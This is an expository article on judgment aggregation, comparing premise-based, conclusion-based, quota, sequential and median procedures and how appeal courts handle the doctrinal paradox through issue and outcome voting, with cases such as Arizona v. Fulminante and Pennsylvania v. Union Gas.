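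Their calculations for smaller groups match Bovens and Rabinowicz's findings. Giving weight to the conclusion helps when the group is small and not very competent, and otherwise it usually hurts. The premise-based procedure also did best in a test where a wrong acceptance counted as a worse error than a wrong rejection. The group in that test had 11 members with competence 0.7, and each premise was 70% likely to be true.

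An outside decision-maker who knew the members' competence and the prior probability of each premise could do better than any rule in the family. A mayor advised by the council, for example, could treat every vote as evidence and calculate the probability that both premises are true. Hartmann and colleagues found that the premise-based procedure does almost as well for typical values.

In the model, the mayor can ignore the members' own conclusions, because each member's judgments on the two premises are independent and the totals on each premise therefore contain all the evidence. But the mayor should pay attention to the margins, which the premise-based procedure ignores. If competence is 0.6 and the priors are even, a premise that passes by five to four is 60% likely to be true, the same as one that passes by two to one, because only the lead matters. A premise that passes by six to three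 is 77% likely to be true. Two premises that each pass by five to four are both true 36% of the time, and two that each pass by six to three are both true 60% of the time. *Voting procedures for complex collective decisions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz 2004) therefore considers a "sophisticated" version of the premise-based procedure that takes the size of each majority into account.

To use the margins properly, the mayor needs to know how competent the members are. Hartmann and colleagues found that overestimating their competence is safer than underestimating it. If the mayor thinks the members are almost infallible, even a narrow majority settles a premise, and the result is the same as under the premise-based procedure. A mayor who thinks they are hardly better than chance will nearly always reject the conclusion, whatever they advise. One who thinks they are worse than chance will treat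 yes votes on a premise as evidence that it is false.

### Unequal competence and shared errors

Real groups seldom meet the theorem's conditions. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that members needn't be equally competent, as long as their average competence is above one half. But when competence varies, the majority in a small group may be less reliable than the group's best member. If one judge is right 90% of the time and her two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only about 79% of the time.

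Shared errors are a more serious problem, because adding members doesn't remove them. Suppose that on half of all questions everyone follows the same opinion leader, who is right 60% of the time, and on the other half the members think for themselves. The majority will then be right at most 80% of the time, however large the group is. Bovens and Rabinowicz report that the jury theorem still holds if such influence isn't too strong, in the sense that the majority is more trustworthy than a single voter. But a large group is no longer almost certain to be right about each premise.

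The advantage of voting on the premises comes from combining the judgments of people who make different mistakes. If every member copied the leader on every question, the two procedures would give the same verdict.

The premises may also be connected with each other. Hartmann and colleagues tested a seven-member model in which the truth of the conclusion makes each premise more or less likely, and found that this connection made little difference. Rules close to the premise-based procedure remained the most accurate at competence two-thirds, but at 0.6, giving the conclusion about the same weight as a premise was slightly better.

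The contract case may be harder to fit. Alabert and Farré call it an extreme example of dependence, because someone who denies that there was a contract must also deny that the defendant broke it. On that reading, judge 3's opinion in the running case is impossible, and so is the paradox. Slavkovik's reading, in which the second premise is about what the defendant would have done under a valid contract, avoids this problem. But a judge's competence on the second premise may still depend on whether she is right about the first, since a judge who has misread the agreement may also misjudge what it required. Alabert and Farré show how to account for such dependence, unequal competence and correlated votes when calculating error rates. A computer can then compare the procedures for a particular group, but general theorems are hard to prove.

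These calculations of a direct vote's accuracy assume that members apply the official criteria in private. Bovens and Rabinowicz ask what happens if professors voting on tenure ignore teaching or add private concerns. The premise-based procedure would at least make them vote on teaching.

### Voters with a shared aim

The models so far assume that members vote honestly, but even members who all want the correct verdict can have reason not to. A vote matters only when it changes the result, so a careful voter should ask what would be true in that case.

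Suppose three judges with competence 0.6 use the premise-based procedure, and each premise is as likely to be true as false. Judge 1 thinks there was both a contract and a breach, and expects her colleagues to vote honestly. Her vote on the contract changes the verdict only if they split on the contract and the court finds a breach. In that case, their votes on the contract cancel out, and her own yes makes a contract 60% likely. Her yes on the breach and at least one colleague's make a breach about 66% likely. The chance that both premises are true is then only about 40%. Since she only wants the court to be right, she should vote against the contract even though her own evidence supports it.

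In *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014) model voters who each have private information about two issues and who all want the group's judgments to be true. They ask which voting rules would let these voters vote honestly and still use all the information they have. They find that in some cases, but not all, the group should decide each issue by a quota, answering yes if the share of yes votes is high enough.

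Quotas work for the three judges. Given the votes, liability is more than 50% likely only if all three judges accept both premises, in which case it is 60% likely. Requiring unanimity on each premise therefore uses the votes as well as any rule could, and it removes judge 1's reason to vote against her evidence. A court with this rule is right 75.4% of the time, slightly more often than a court that always rules for the defendant, which is right 75% of the time.

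With five judges, no pair of quotas, one for each premise, always gives the verdict more likely to be right. If the judges vote five to none for one premise and three to two for the other, liability is 53% likely, so the court should accept it. If they vote four to one and three to two, liability is only 46% likely. The court should therefore accept three votes for one premise only when all five judges accept the other, but a fixed quota for one premise can't depend on the votes for the other.

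The right rule also depends on how competent the members are and how likely the premises were to be true beforehand, so a group that sets quotas in advance may get them wrong. *Truth-tracking judgment aggregation over interconnected issues* (Bozbay 2015) shows that with two independent issues there is always a rule that uses all the information of honest voters, but with connected issues there may be no such rule.

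In *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, De Clippel and Eliaz (2013) keep the voting rule fixed and let the voters adapt to it. Members agree on which combinations of premises justify a decision, and each gets an imperfect signal about the premises. The group votes either on every premise or only on the decision, with the same supermajority threshold in both cases. They compare the symmetric equilibria of the two procedures, in which all members follow the same strategy and no member could improve the group's expected result by voting differently.

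De Clippel and Eliaz proved that voting on the premises can always do at least as well as voting on the decision. They start from any equilibrium of voting on the decision, and choose one combination of premises that leads to yes and one that leads to no. Members who would have voted yes on the decision submit the first combination, and those who would have voted no submit the second. The group then makes the same decisions as before, and these ballots are also an equilibrium. But as with the outcome-oriented judges, the ballots no longer reveal what members think of the premises.

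Voting on the premises can also do strictly better than voting on the decision. In one of their examples, three people should say yes if at least two of three premises are true. The most likely case, with a probability of 40%, is that only the first and last premises are true. Each person then has an even chance of seeing this, and otherwise notices only one of the two true premises. In every other case, they all see the truth. If they vote honestly on the premises, different majorities can accept the two true premises, and the group errs 12.5% of the time. If they vote on the decision and all use the same strategy, the group errs at least 17.2% of the time.

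In large groups, this advantage almost always becomes negligible, because a suitable strategy makes voting on the decision nearly perfect too. Honest voters need a competence above 0.707 for that. With competence 0.6, about 36% of a large group accept both premises if both are true, and about 24% do if only one is, so an honest majority always votes no. But suppose that everyone who accepts both premises votes yes, and everyone else also votes yes with a probability of 30%. Then about 55% vote yes if both premises are true, 47% if only one is, and 41% if neither is, so the majority is right in all three cases.

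A real electorate seems unlikely to do this. The members would have to know their own competence, work out the right probability and trust one another to use it. Honest votes on the two premises would give a large group the same accuracy without this coordination.

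## Quotas, priority orders and numerical estimates

A group can change almost any step of the premise-based procedure. It can require more than a majority for a premise, decide its questions in a fixed order, start from the conclusion, or estimate numbers instead of answering yes or no.

### Quotas

Under a premise-based quota rule, the group accepts a premise if the number of members who accept it reaches a fixed quota, and then deduces the conclusions as usual. A criminal court could use quotas to reflect the prosecution's burden of proof. Suppose it convicts only if the defendant committed the act and intended it, and six of the nine judges must agree on each. A five-to-four vote for intent then leads to an acquittal. The rule is uniform when every premise has the same quota, as in this example. *Complexity of manipulation and bribery in judgment aggregation* (Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues,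 2015) extended the hardness results for manipulation to uniform rules.

The quota for a premise also determines how many votes its negation should need. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List 2007) shows that a group of n members always accepts exactly one of p and "not p" if and only if the two quotas add up to n + 1. If intent needs six votes out of nine, "no intent" should need four. If both needed six, a five-to-four split would leave the question open, and if both needed four, the same split would lead the court to accept both. Dietrich's convention for ties also uses quotas that add up to n + 1. On a four-judge court, "there was a contract" needs three votes and "there was no contract" needs two.

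Raising the quota for a premise can therefore make one conclusion harder to reach and another easier. Suppose the five-member tenure committee from earlier raises the quota for good research to four. Only three members think the candidate's research is good, so the committee finds that it is not. It still finds by three to two that she teaches well, so it offers her the teaching-only contract, which only member 4 wants.

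Quotas can limit how far the result departs from members' own conclusions. Suppose each of the two elements before the criminal court passes with six of the nine votes, so three judges reject each element. If no judge rejects both, only three would convict. With a quota of seven, at most two judges reject each element that passes, so at least five would convict. In general, if k premises each pass with a quota of m in a group of n members, at least n − k(n − m) members accept them all. With three elements, the nine judges would need a quota of eight to guarantee that a majority favours conviction when all three pass.

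When the premises are logically independent, the result is always consistent if the quotas for each premise and its negation add up to n + 1. When the premises are connected, the result can be inconsistent. Suppose nine judges vote on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant is liable for breaking it, with quotas of six for the contract and five for liability. If five judges hold the defendant liable and the other four deny that there was a contract, the court rules both that there was no contract and that the defendant is liable for breaking it. To prevent this, the quota for liability must be at least as high as the quota for the contract.

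For premises with larger minimal inconsistent sets, Dietrich and List proved that a uniform quota guarantees consistency exactly when it is above n − n/z, where z is the size of the largest such set. For the eleven technicians' premises, z is three, so they need a quota of at least eight. With a quota of seven, they would find that components 1, 2 and 3 all work, which contradicts what they know. With a quota of eight, they find only that component 1 works. They can deduce that either component 3 is faulty or components 2 and 4 both are, but not which.

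Dietrich and List show that a group can rarely avoid deduction by setting a quota for every proposition, including the conclusions. If the agenda is a, b and "if a then b", the only quotas that always give a complete and consistent result are those of the oligarchy described earlier, with every member as an oligarch. A single vote is then enough to reject a or to accept b. In the earlier cabinet example, some ministers think the country can't afford a deficit and some want to raise education spending, so the cabinet would find that the country can't afford a deficit and raise spending anyway. Dietrich and List call the rule questionable.

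### Voting in sequence

Many groups take up connected questions one at a time and treat their earlier decisions as binding. List (2004) studied this process in *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions*. The group takes a majority vote on each question unless its earlier verdicts imply an answer, which it then adopts. It never contradicts itself, and if it has an odd number of members, it answers every question.

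The result can depend on the order, as the three judges show:

| Order of questions | Verdicts by vote | Verdict by deduction | Judge with the same opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liability | contract; breach | liable | Judge 1 |
| Liability, contract, breach | not liable; contract | no breach | Judge 2 |
| Liability, breach, contract | not liable; breach | no contract | Judge 3 |

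The first row shows the premise-based procedure. In the second row, the court has already found that there was a contract and that the defendant is not liable, so it must find no breach, although two judges think there was one. The other three possible orders give no new results, because the court always overrules the majority on whichever question comes last.

A priority order also settles any conclusion that the earlier verdicts leave open, which a plain list of premises does not. But the choice of order can matter as much as the choice of premises. List proved that the order can change a verdict exactly when separate majority votes would contradict one another. For the court, this happens in the six profiles that produce the doctrinal paradox.

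The working-paper version, *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002), describes a government of three ministers. One wants to spend more on education and health, another on education and defence, and the third on health and defence. None of them wants higher taxes, and they agree that the government can afford two of the increases without raising taxes, but not all three.

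If the government starts with taxes, it unanimously refuses to raise them. It then approves the increases for education and health, each by two to one, and has to reject the defence increase, which two ministers support. If it starts with spending, it approves all three increases and has to raise taxes against the wishes of every minister.

Ministers can also exploit the order by voting insincerely. Suppose the government starts with taxes and the third minister cares more about defence than about health. She can vote against the health increase so that it fails and the government can afford the defence increase when it comes up. Dietrich and List found that under mild conditions, a sequential rule is strategy-proof only if the order never matters. Requiring unanimity for every decision achieves this, but it leaves every disputed question undecided unless earlier decisions settle it.

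List gives several reasons a group might still want earlier decisions to bind later ones. Courts have to respect precedent, governments lose credibility when they break commitments, and some decisions are expensive to reverse. A group without such reasons could instead revise its old verdicts to fit the new one.

The order can also reflect which questions are more basic. Dietrich and List give the example of a government that must decide whether another country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether action is right if and only if the country has the weapons. Two of the three members deny that it has them, two accept the principle, and two favour action. If the government votes on the weapons and the principle first, it takes no action. If it votes on the action and the principle first, it has to conclude that the country has the weapons, although two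 members think it doesn't. Dietrich and List find the second result more disturbing, and that result is a good reason to settle questions of fact before the decisions that depend on them.

A group can also let the votes determine the order, so that nobody has to pick one. Under the ranked agenda rule, which Slavkovik describes, the group accepts judgments in order of support, starting with the most popular, and skips any that contradict those already accepted. In Slavkovik's example, 13 of 17 members accept q and 11 accept "not (p and q)", so the group accepts both and must reject p. In the case of the three judges, however, the majorities are all the same size, so the rule produces all three judges' opinions as tied results.

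Under any sequential rule, the group must check at each step whether its earlier verdicts settle the next question. This check can be slow on a large agenda, for the same reasons that deduction from compound premises is slow. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) shows that the check can be done efficiently on one agenda of judgments about what is possible or necessary.

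### Starting from the conclusion

If a group using the conclusion-based procedure rejects a conclusion such as "p and q", it is left without findings on the premises. Pigozzi, Slavkovik and van der Torre try to fill this gap in *A complete conclusion-based procedure for judgment aggregation*. They argue that many groups care more about the decision than about the reasons, as when a department chooses a new colleague. In their procedure, the group therefore takes a majority vote on the conclusion first. It then adopts the combination of answers on the premises that justifies the verdict and has the smallest total distance from the members' own answers.

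In one example, three doctors want to rule out disease X before starting a treatment. The patient is free of X if conditions a, b and c are all present, if all three are absent, or if only c is present.

| | a | b | c | Free of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Doctor B | no | no | no | yes |
| Doctor C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | yes |

Under the premise-based procedure, the doctors find a and b but not c, and conclude that the patient may have X. Under the complete conclusion-based procedure, they first decide by two votes to one that the patient is free of X, and then look for reasons. They record that the patient has all three conditions, because "all present" differs from their individual answers in four places, fewer than "all absent" (five) or "only c" (six).

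Doctor C's answers count in this step even though she lost the vote on X. If only A's and B's answers counted, the three combinations would tie at a total distance of three. Pigozzi and colleagues argue that including everyone makes a correct result more likely, because there are more independent judgments, and gives the decision a broader base.

The findings can still have less support than they appear to. Only doctor A thinks the patient has condition c, so a colleague who later treated the patient for it would be relying on a diagnosis that the other two doctors disagreed with. The group has chosen its reasons to fit a verdict it had already reached. This may be acceptable for a hiring decision, but it is hard to reconcile with a court's duty to derive its verdict from its findings.

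The procedure also fails to give the three judges a complete answer. They find for the defendant by two to one. "Contract but no breach" and "breach but no contract" are then equally close to their views, so the court still can't say which premise failed. Pigozzi and colleagues mention breaking such ties by random selection or an extra vote, but advise against random selection when the findings may influence later decisions, as a court's do.

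The procedure can even reject a premise that everyone accepts. Pigozzi and colleagues construct a case with thirteen premises in which all three members accept the last one, and each also accepts four of the other twelve, with no overlap. The decision rule allows the group's conclusion only if the answers match one member's exactly or if all thirteen premises are false. Adopting any one member's answers produces 16 disagreements with the other two members, while rejecting every premise produces 15 disagreements across all three, so the group rejects the unanimous premise. This can't happen if the conclusion requires all of the premises or at least one of them. For other conclusions, the group can prevent it by considering only combinations that include every unanimous premise. At least one such combination is always available, because everyone in the majority on the conclusion accepts one.

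Members can gain from lying about the premises, though not about the conclusion. In the tenure committee, three of the five members oppose tenure, and the procedure gives a tie between blaming the candidate's research and blaming her teaching. Member 5 thinks both are poor. If he mainly wants the record to show that her research is poor, he can claim that she teaches well. Four members then rate her teaching as good and only three rate her research as good, so the committee blames her research. Pigozzi and colleagues proved that such lies can improve a member's result on a single premise. But if a member's full set of premise answers would not win when she votes honestly, she can't get the group to adopt it by submitting a different set that supports the same conclusion.

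A group that doesn't want to favour either the premises or the conclusion could treat its votes as degrees of belief. *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) proposes a method that starts with the share of members who accept each proposition. If several propositions together imply another, the group raises its belief in the implied one to at least the level of the weakest of them. The group repeats this step until nothing changes, then accepts each proposition it believes more strongly than the proposition's negation.

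For the three judges, belief in p and in q starts at two-thirds. Because p and q together imply liability, belief in liability rises from one-third to two-thirds, the same level as belief in "not liable". Likewise, q and "not liable" imply "not p", so belief in "not p" also rises to two-thirds. Every proposition ends up level with its negation, so in this doctrinal paradox the court is undecided about everything. The method respects unanimity, and it follows the majority verdicts whenever they are consistent.

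### Numerical estimates

Expert panels often have to estimate quantities. Dietrich and List extended judgment aggregation to such cases in their 2026 paper, mostly using the median, the middle value when the estimates are ranked. They cite Francis Galton's 1907 report on a fair where about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Unlike the average, the median barely moves if a few people guess zero or a million, and nobody can pull it towards their own estimate by exaggerating.

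When the quantities are connected, taking the median of each can produce an inconsistent set of estimates. In Dietrich and List's example, three experts forecast a country's productivity (GDP per worker), employment and GDP. GDP must equal productivity times employment, and each expert's figures satisfy this equation.

| | Productivity (euros per worker) | Employment (workers) | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
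| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

The median productivity times the median employment is 2,756 billion euros, but the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. Averaging also produces a mismatch, since the average productivity times the average employment is 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

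The medians conflict because they don't all come from the same person. Expert 3 is in the middle on productivity and employment but has the lowest GDP estimate. If one expert were in the middle on every question, the medians would be that expert's figures. Dietrich and List point out that this always happens in an odd-sized group if, for any two members, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every question. Experts 1 and 2 don't fit this pattern, because expert 1 expects higher productivity but lower employment than expert 2.

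To apply the premise-based procedure, the panel chooses two of the quantities as premises, takes the median estimate of each, and calculates the third from the equation:

| Premises | Productivity (euros per worker) | Employment (workers) | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, employment | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Productivity, GDP | 106,000 | 27.4 million | 2,900 billion |
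| Employment, GDP | 111,500 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

Each row satisfies the equation, apart from rounding. Using productivity and GDP as the premises, instead of productivity and employment, raises the GDP forecast by 144 billion euros, or about 5%. In the court's case, every pair of premises produced an outcome that matched some judge's opinion. Here, only the top row matches an expert's forecast, and the other two are compromises that no expert proposed.

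Dietrich and List see advantages in the premise-based approach. Its estimates are always consistent, and no expert can manipulate a premise, just as in yes-or-no cases. It seems most natural when some quantities depend on others, because the panel can then estimate the basic ones and calculate the rest.

The median should be fairly accurate on the premises. Dietrich and List proved a version of the jury theorem for medians, in which a person is competent on a quantity if she is more than 50% likely not to overestimate it and more than 50% likely not to underestimate it. If the members are independent and always competent, the probability that the median is exactly right approaches 1 as the group grows. If they are competent more often than not but misleading evidence sometimes affects everyone, larger groups are still more reliable, but the probability does not approach 1.

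These advantages don't fully extend to the derived quantity. If the productivity and employment estimates are both 2% too high, the GDP estimate is about 4% too high. An expert can also manipulate the GDP estimate. Expert 1 thinks GDP will be 2,900 billion euros, but the panel's figure is 2,756 billion when productivity and employment are the premises. If she raises her employment estimate from 25 million to about 27.4 million, it becomes the median and the panel's GDP forecast rises to her 2,900 billion. However, this moves the panel's employment figure further from her real estimate.

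Dietrich and List's main reservation is that the results depend on the choice of premises. They think this may not matter when it is clear which variables depend on which. But in the economy or the climate, many variables influence one another, and there may be no clear criterion for choosing the premises. A finance ministry could then raise its GDP forecast by choosing different premises, without changing any expert's estimates.

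### A different logic

A group can also change the rules of deduction. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, use judgment aggregation to study sentences whose meaning is unclear. Instead of members with different opinions, they consider different reasonable interpretations of the words. For example, a nineteenth-century court in New York had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil. It was fish oil on an everyday interpretation, because people called sea creatures fish, but not on a scientific one, because whales are mammals.

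According to supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every reasonable interpretation, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "Whale oil is fish oil" is then neither true nor false. But "whale oil is fish oil or it isn't" is true, because it is true on both interpretations. Some philosophers object that an "or" sentence shouldn't be true when neither of its parts is.

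A three-valued system called Strong Kleene logic avoids this, and List and colleagues show that it is a kind of premise-based procedure. The premises are the atomic sentences. Each is true if all interpretations agree that it is true, false if they all agree that it is false, and "neither" if they disagree. Fixed rules then give the value of every compound sentence:

- "Not x" is true if x is false, false if x is true, and neither if x is neither.
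- "x and y" is true if both parts are true, false if at least one part is false, and neither in all other cases.
- "x or y" is true if at least one part is true, false if both parts are false, and neither in all other cases.

If we treat the three judges as three interpretations, p and q are each "neither", since the judges disagree about both. So are the compound sentences "p and q" and "p or q", even though all three judges accept "p or q". Like majority voting on the premises, strong Kleene logic can therefore fail to preserve a unanimous judgment, but it leaves the sentence without a truth value instead of making it false.

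List and colleagues also recover a companion system, the Logic of Paradox, in which a sentence can be both true and false. An atomic sentence is true if at least one interpretation makes it true, and false if at least one makes it false. On the judges' table, p, q and "p and q" are therefore each both true and false.

The choice of deduction rules matters even when the group agrees on a premise. Suppose all the judges find that the defendant broke the contract (p) but disagree about whether he did so deliberately (q), and the law makes him liable for either a deliberate or an accidental breach, "(p and q) or (p and not q)". In ordinary logic, p makes him liable whether or not q is true. In Strong Kleene logic, both halves of the condition are neither true nor false, so the whole condition is too, and the court can't rule against him even though every judge would hold him liable.

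## Use in courts and committees

Every court with more than one judge has to decide whether the judges vote on who wins or on each question that determines who wins, and courts seldom say which method they use. Lawyers call the first method outcome voting, which corresponds to the conclusion-based procedure, and the second issue voting, which corresponds to the premise-based procedure.

### How appeal courts normally vote

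American appeal courts normally vote on the outcome. Cameron and Kornhauser (2013), in *Bargaining on Appellate Courts*, describe two stages. First, all the judges vote on who wins, and a simple majority decides. Then only the judges on the winning side settle the legal rule the case will stand for, and the rule is definitive only if a majority of the whole court supports it. When a nine-member court splits five to four, all five judges in the majority must agree on the rule for it to be definitive.

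In the contract case, judges 2 and 3 both rule for the defendant, judge 2 because there was no breach and judge 3 because there was no contract. A rule needs two votes, but the court has no reason for its decision that two of its judges accept. Judge 1 agrees with judge 2 that there was a contract and with judge 3 that there was a breach, but has no part in the second stage because judge 1 is on the losing side.

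Under issue voting, the judges vote on the contract and on the breach, and each then treats both majority answers as settled. They still vote formally on the outcome, because the court's order has to name a winner. Judge 2 would vote against the defendant, although she would have ruled for him sitting alone.

The two methods can also give different results when either of two grounds is enough, as in *National Mutual v. Tidewater* (1949). Congress had let residents of Washington, D.C. sue people from other states in federal court. Three justices of the Supreme Court thought Congress could do this under its power over the capital. Two rejected that argument but thought the capital counted as a state for this purpose. The other four rejected both arguments. The Court upheld the law by five votes to four, although six justices rejected the first ground and seven rejected the second.

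### A murder conviction with three questions

In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), one justice's decision to vote by issue changed the result. A jury had convicted Oreste Fulminante of murdering his 11-year-old stepdaughter, and the trial court had sentenced him to death. While in prison for another crime, he had confessed to a fellow inmate, a paid FBI informant who had offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth. Arizona's highest court ordered a new trial without this confession, and the state appealed.

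The U.S. Supreme Court had to answer three questions. Did the informant coerce the confession? If so, could using a coerced confession ever be a harmless error, meaning one that leaves the conviction standing because it made no difference to the verdict? And if it could, was the error harmless in this trial? Fulminante was entitled to a new trial if the confession was coerced and using it either could never be a harmless error or was not harmless in this trial.

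| Justices | Coerced confession? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless in this trial? | Result of their own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | new trial |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | conviction stands |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | conviction stands |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | conviction stands |
| Souter | no | yes | no answer | conviction stands |
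| Majority | yes, 5–4 | yes, 5–4 | no, 5–3 | conviction stands, 5–4 |

The majority answers on the three questions entail a new trial, but five justices' own answers led them to the opposite result. Kennedy resolved the conflict. He still thought that the confession was not coerced, but he accepted the majority's finding that it was, "in the interests of providing a clear mandate" to the Arizona court in a capital case. He then found that the error was not harmless and voted for a new trial, which Fulminante got by five votes to four.

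If Kennedy had voted according to his own reasoning, the conviction would have stood, but the Arizona court would have struggled to see why. Four of the five justices on the winning side would have said that there was no coercion, and Scalia would have said that the error was harmless. A majority rejected each of these claims. If all nine justices had voted by issue, the order for a new trial would have been unanimous.

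Issue voting works only if people who lose on one question go on to answer the next. White and the three justices who agreed with him thought that a coerced confession could never be harmless, so on their own view the third question didn't arise, but they still answered it, as the third column shows. Without their four votes, the Court would have found the error harmless by three to one, and the conviction would have stood under issue voting.

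### The argument over issue voting

The lawyer David Post and the economist Steven Salop argued for issue voting in a 1992 article. Post summarises their argument in *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit*, a 2015 post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. They thought that outcome voting gives lower courts no guidance, makes precedent incoherent, and loses the benefits of deciding together. The contract case illustrates the first problem. A trial judge who reads the decision learns that this defendant won. If the next case has the same alleged breach but an undisputed contract, she can't tell from the decision how to rule. Under issue voting, she would have learned that a majority considers such conduct a breach.

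The main opponent was John Rogers, a law professor who later became a federal judge. Rogers (1991), in *I Vote This Way Because I'm Wrong*, examined some 150 Supreme Court cases in which a justice could have affected the result by deferring to colleagues on one issue, and found that no justice had done so. The clearest examples are 14 cases, and possibly two more, in which every justice gave a view on both decisive questions. Rogers (1996), in *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts*, counts two justices in a single 1971 case as the only exceptions before Justice White in 1989 and Justice Kennedy in *Fulminante*.

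White cast his vote in *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas*, a case about whether a state could be made to share the cost of cleaning up pollution. The state could be made to pay if Congress had written the law to cover states and the Constitution allowed Congress to do that. Four justices accepted both premises and three accepted neither. White accepted only the second and Scalia only the first, so each premise had five votes, but only four justices accepted both. White argued for six pages that the law did not cover states. He then accepted the majority's view that it did and cast the deciding vote to let the case against Pennsylvania go ahead. Scalia, who was outvoted on the second premise, followed his own view and voted against letting the case go ahead.

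Rogers points out that White could equally have written that the constitutional question made no difference because the law did not cover states. Scalia could have written White's sentence with the two issues swapped. Neither justice explained his choice. Rogers argues that a vote that settles the parties' rights without a stated justification is arbitrary, and that judges who cast such votes give up their claim to decide by reason.

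This objection is strong against White but weak against issue voting as a general rule. If White and Scalia had both voted by outcome, Pennsylvania would have won five to four. If both had voted by issue, it would have lost six to three. Either rule would have made the result predictable. The result was arbitrary because each justice chose his own method, so the winner depended on which of them happened to defer. The 150 cases show that outcome voting is the custom, so people can expect it, but not that it's the better method.

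*Union Gas* shows a weakness of issue voting that is easy to miss in Post and Salop's argument from guidance. White agreed with four other justices that Congress had the power it claimed, but he said he disagreed with much of their reasoning. A majority therefore agreed on the constitutional question without agreeing on the reason, and the Court overruled the decision seven years later. Issue voting guarantees an answer to each question on the list, but the judges can still be just as divided over the reasons for those answers.

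Rogers describes Post and Salop as saying that a judge should always defer to the majority on an issue. Post summarizes their position more mildly, saying that issue voting is better in most cases. In *Issues and Outcomes, Guidance, and Indeterminacy* (1996), Post and Salop concede that their first article had not settled the matter, but they remain unpersuaded that outcome voting is better.

### A panel that argued about its own method

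Post's blog post described a supermarket dispute that exactly matches the contract table. Hanover Realty had agreed to build a Wegmans store on its land in New Jersey. The owner of the local ShopRite filed a series of challenges to the permits, and Hanover sued it under antitrust law. The appeals court had to decide both whether Hanover could bring such a claim when it neither competed with ShopRite nor shopped there, and whether ShopRite's owner was immune because the law protects people who petition the government.

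| Judge | Hanover can bring the claim | ShopRite's owner is not immune | Result of the judge's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuentes | yes | yes | the suit goes ahead |
| Ambro | no | yes | the suit fails |
| Greenberg | yes | no | the suit fails |

Judge Ambro treated the majority's answer on the first question as binding and voted to let the suit go ahead. He explained why at length, which makes his opinion more useful than White's or Kennedy's. His rule of thumb was that judges should vote by issue when the questions could have reached the court as separate appeals had the law allowed appeals before the end of a case.

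Suppose each question could be appealed as soon as the trial court decided it. Hanover wins the first question at trial, ShopRite's owner appeals, and Hanover wins again with the votes of Fuentes and Greenberg. The case goes back, the trial court finds ShopRite's owner immune, and this time Hanover appeals and wins with the votes of Fuentes and Ambro. Nobody would think that Hanover had won unfairly, although two of the three judges would have ended the suit if they had heard both questions at once. Courts make people save up their appeals to avoid delay and expense, and it would be odd if that also changed who wins.

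In his dissent, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy post, Judge Greenberg wrote that a panel should reach the result that follows from its members' independent views, and that this took only simple arithmetic, since "two out of three is a majority". Long-standing practice supported him. But the same arithmetic supports Ambro equally well, because he could point to two such majorities.

Ambro's argument covers questions that arise in a fixed order and that a court could have decided on different days. It is less convincing for questions that judges can divide up as they like, since lawyers would have a reason to look for the division that suits their client. Ambro thought that professional norms would mostly prevent this. He also declined to promise always to vote by issue, and suggested that in a death penalty case the outcome might matter more than the method. Kennedy had concluded nearly the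 opposite, citing the death sentence as a reason to defer.

### Voting on how to vote

Kornhauser and Sager thought that neither method was always better and proposed a "metavote", in which judges who face the paradox discuss which method suits the case and then vote on which to use. The discussion would cover whether the outcome or the reasons matter more, whether the issues are independent, how serious the consequences are, and what lower courts need to know. According to Rich and Knowlton's summary in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents* (2025), Kornhauser and Sager later suggested that outcomes should count for more when a group is combining preferences, and premises when it is trying to find the truth.

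In a metavote on which method to use, the judges already know which winner each method produces. The two methods always disagree in the paradox, so a judge who cares only about the result will vote for the method that produces the result they want. Judges 2 and 3 would choose outcome voting and judge 1 would choose issue voting. A metavote among such judges therefore gives the same result as an outcome vote.

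Judges don't have to behave this way. Ambro chose the method that defeated his own view of the case, and Post notes that Fuentes endorsed issue voting in a footnote, so the panel in effect held a two-to-one metavote. Rich and Knowlton observe that Kornhauser and Sager leave open whether a court should hold its metavote in every difficult case or once and for all. Holding it once and for all seems clearly better, for the same reason that a group should choose its premises before a case arises.

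### Rules in other countries

Some legal systems settle the choice of procedure by statute. Italy's Code of Criminal Procedure requires every judge on a panel to vote on each question, however they voted on the others, and resolves most ties in the defendant's favour. Germany's Courts Constitution Act forbids a judge to refuse to vote on a question because they were outvoted on an earlier one. In *Fulminante*, Kennedy chose to go on to the next question after being outvoted on the first, and the law in either country would have required him to do so.

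Such rules still do not settle what counts as a question. German criminal procedure treats guilt as a single question, which includes any circumstances that would excuse the defendant, and requires a two-thirds majority to find against him. If three judges each voted to acquit for a different reason, they would all vote no on that question, and the paradox would not occur.

According to Rich and Knowlton, Italian courts don't publish judges' disagreements, and the Supreme Court of India is mostly unanimous because its judges customarily defer to senior colleagues. Deference makes a contradiction less likely, but it violates anonymity because a senior judge's opinion counts for more than a junior judge's.

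Rich and Knowlton use Canada's Supreme Court, which publishes all its judges' opinions, to argue that courts can escape the dilemma altogether. A majority on the outcome decides the case, and a majority on any issue can become precedent, even if some of the judges who form it dissented from the outcome. In *R. v. Tutton* (1989), three of the nine judges took no part in the judgment and the other six split evenly, so the lower court's decision stood. Canadian courts and law schools still cite the case on criminal intent.

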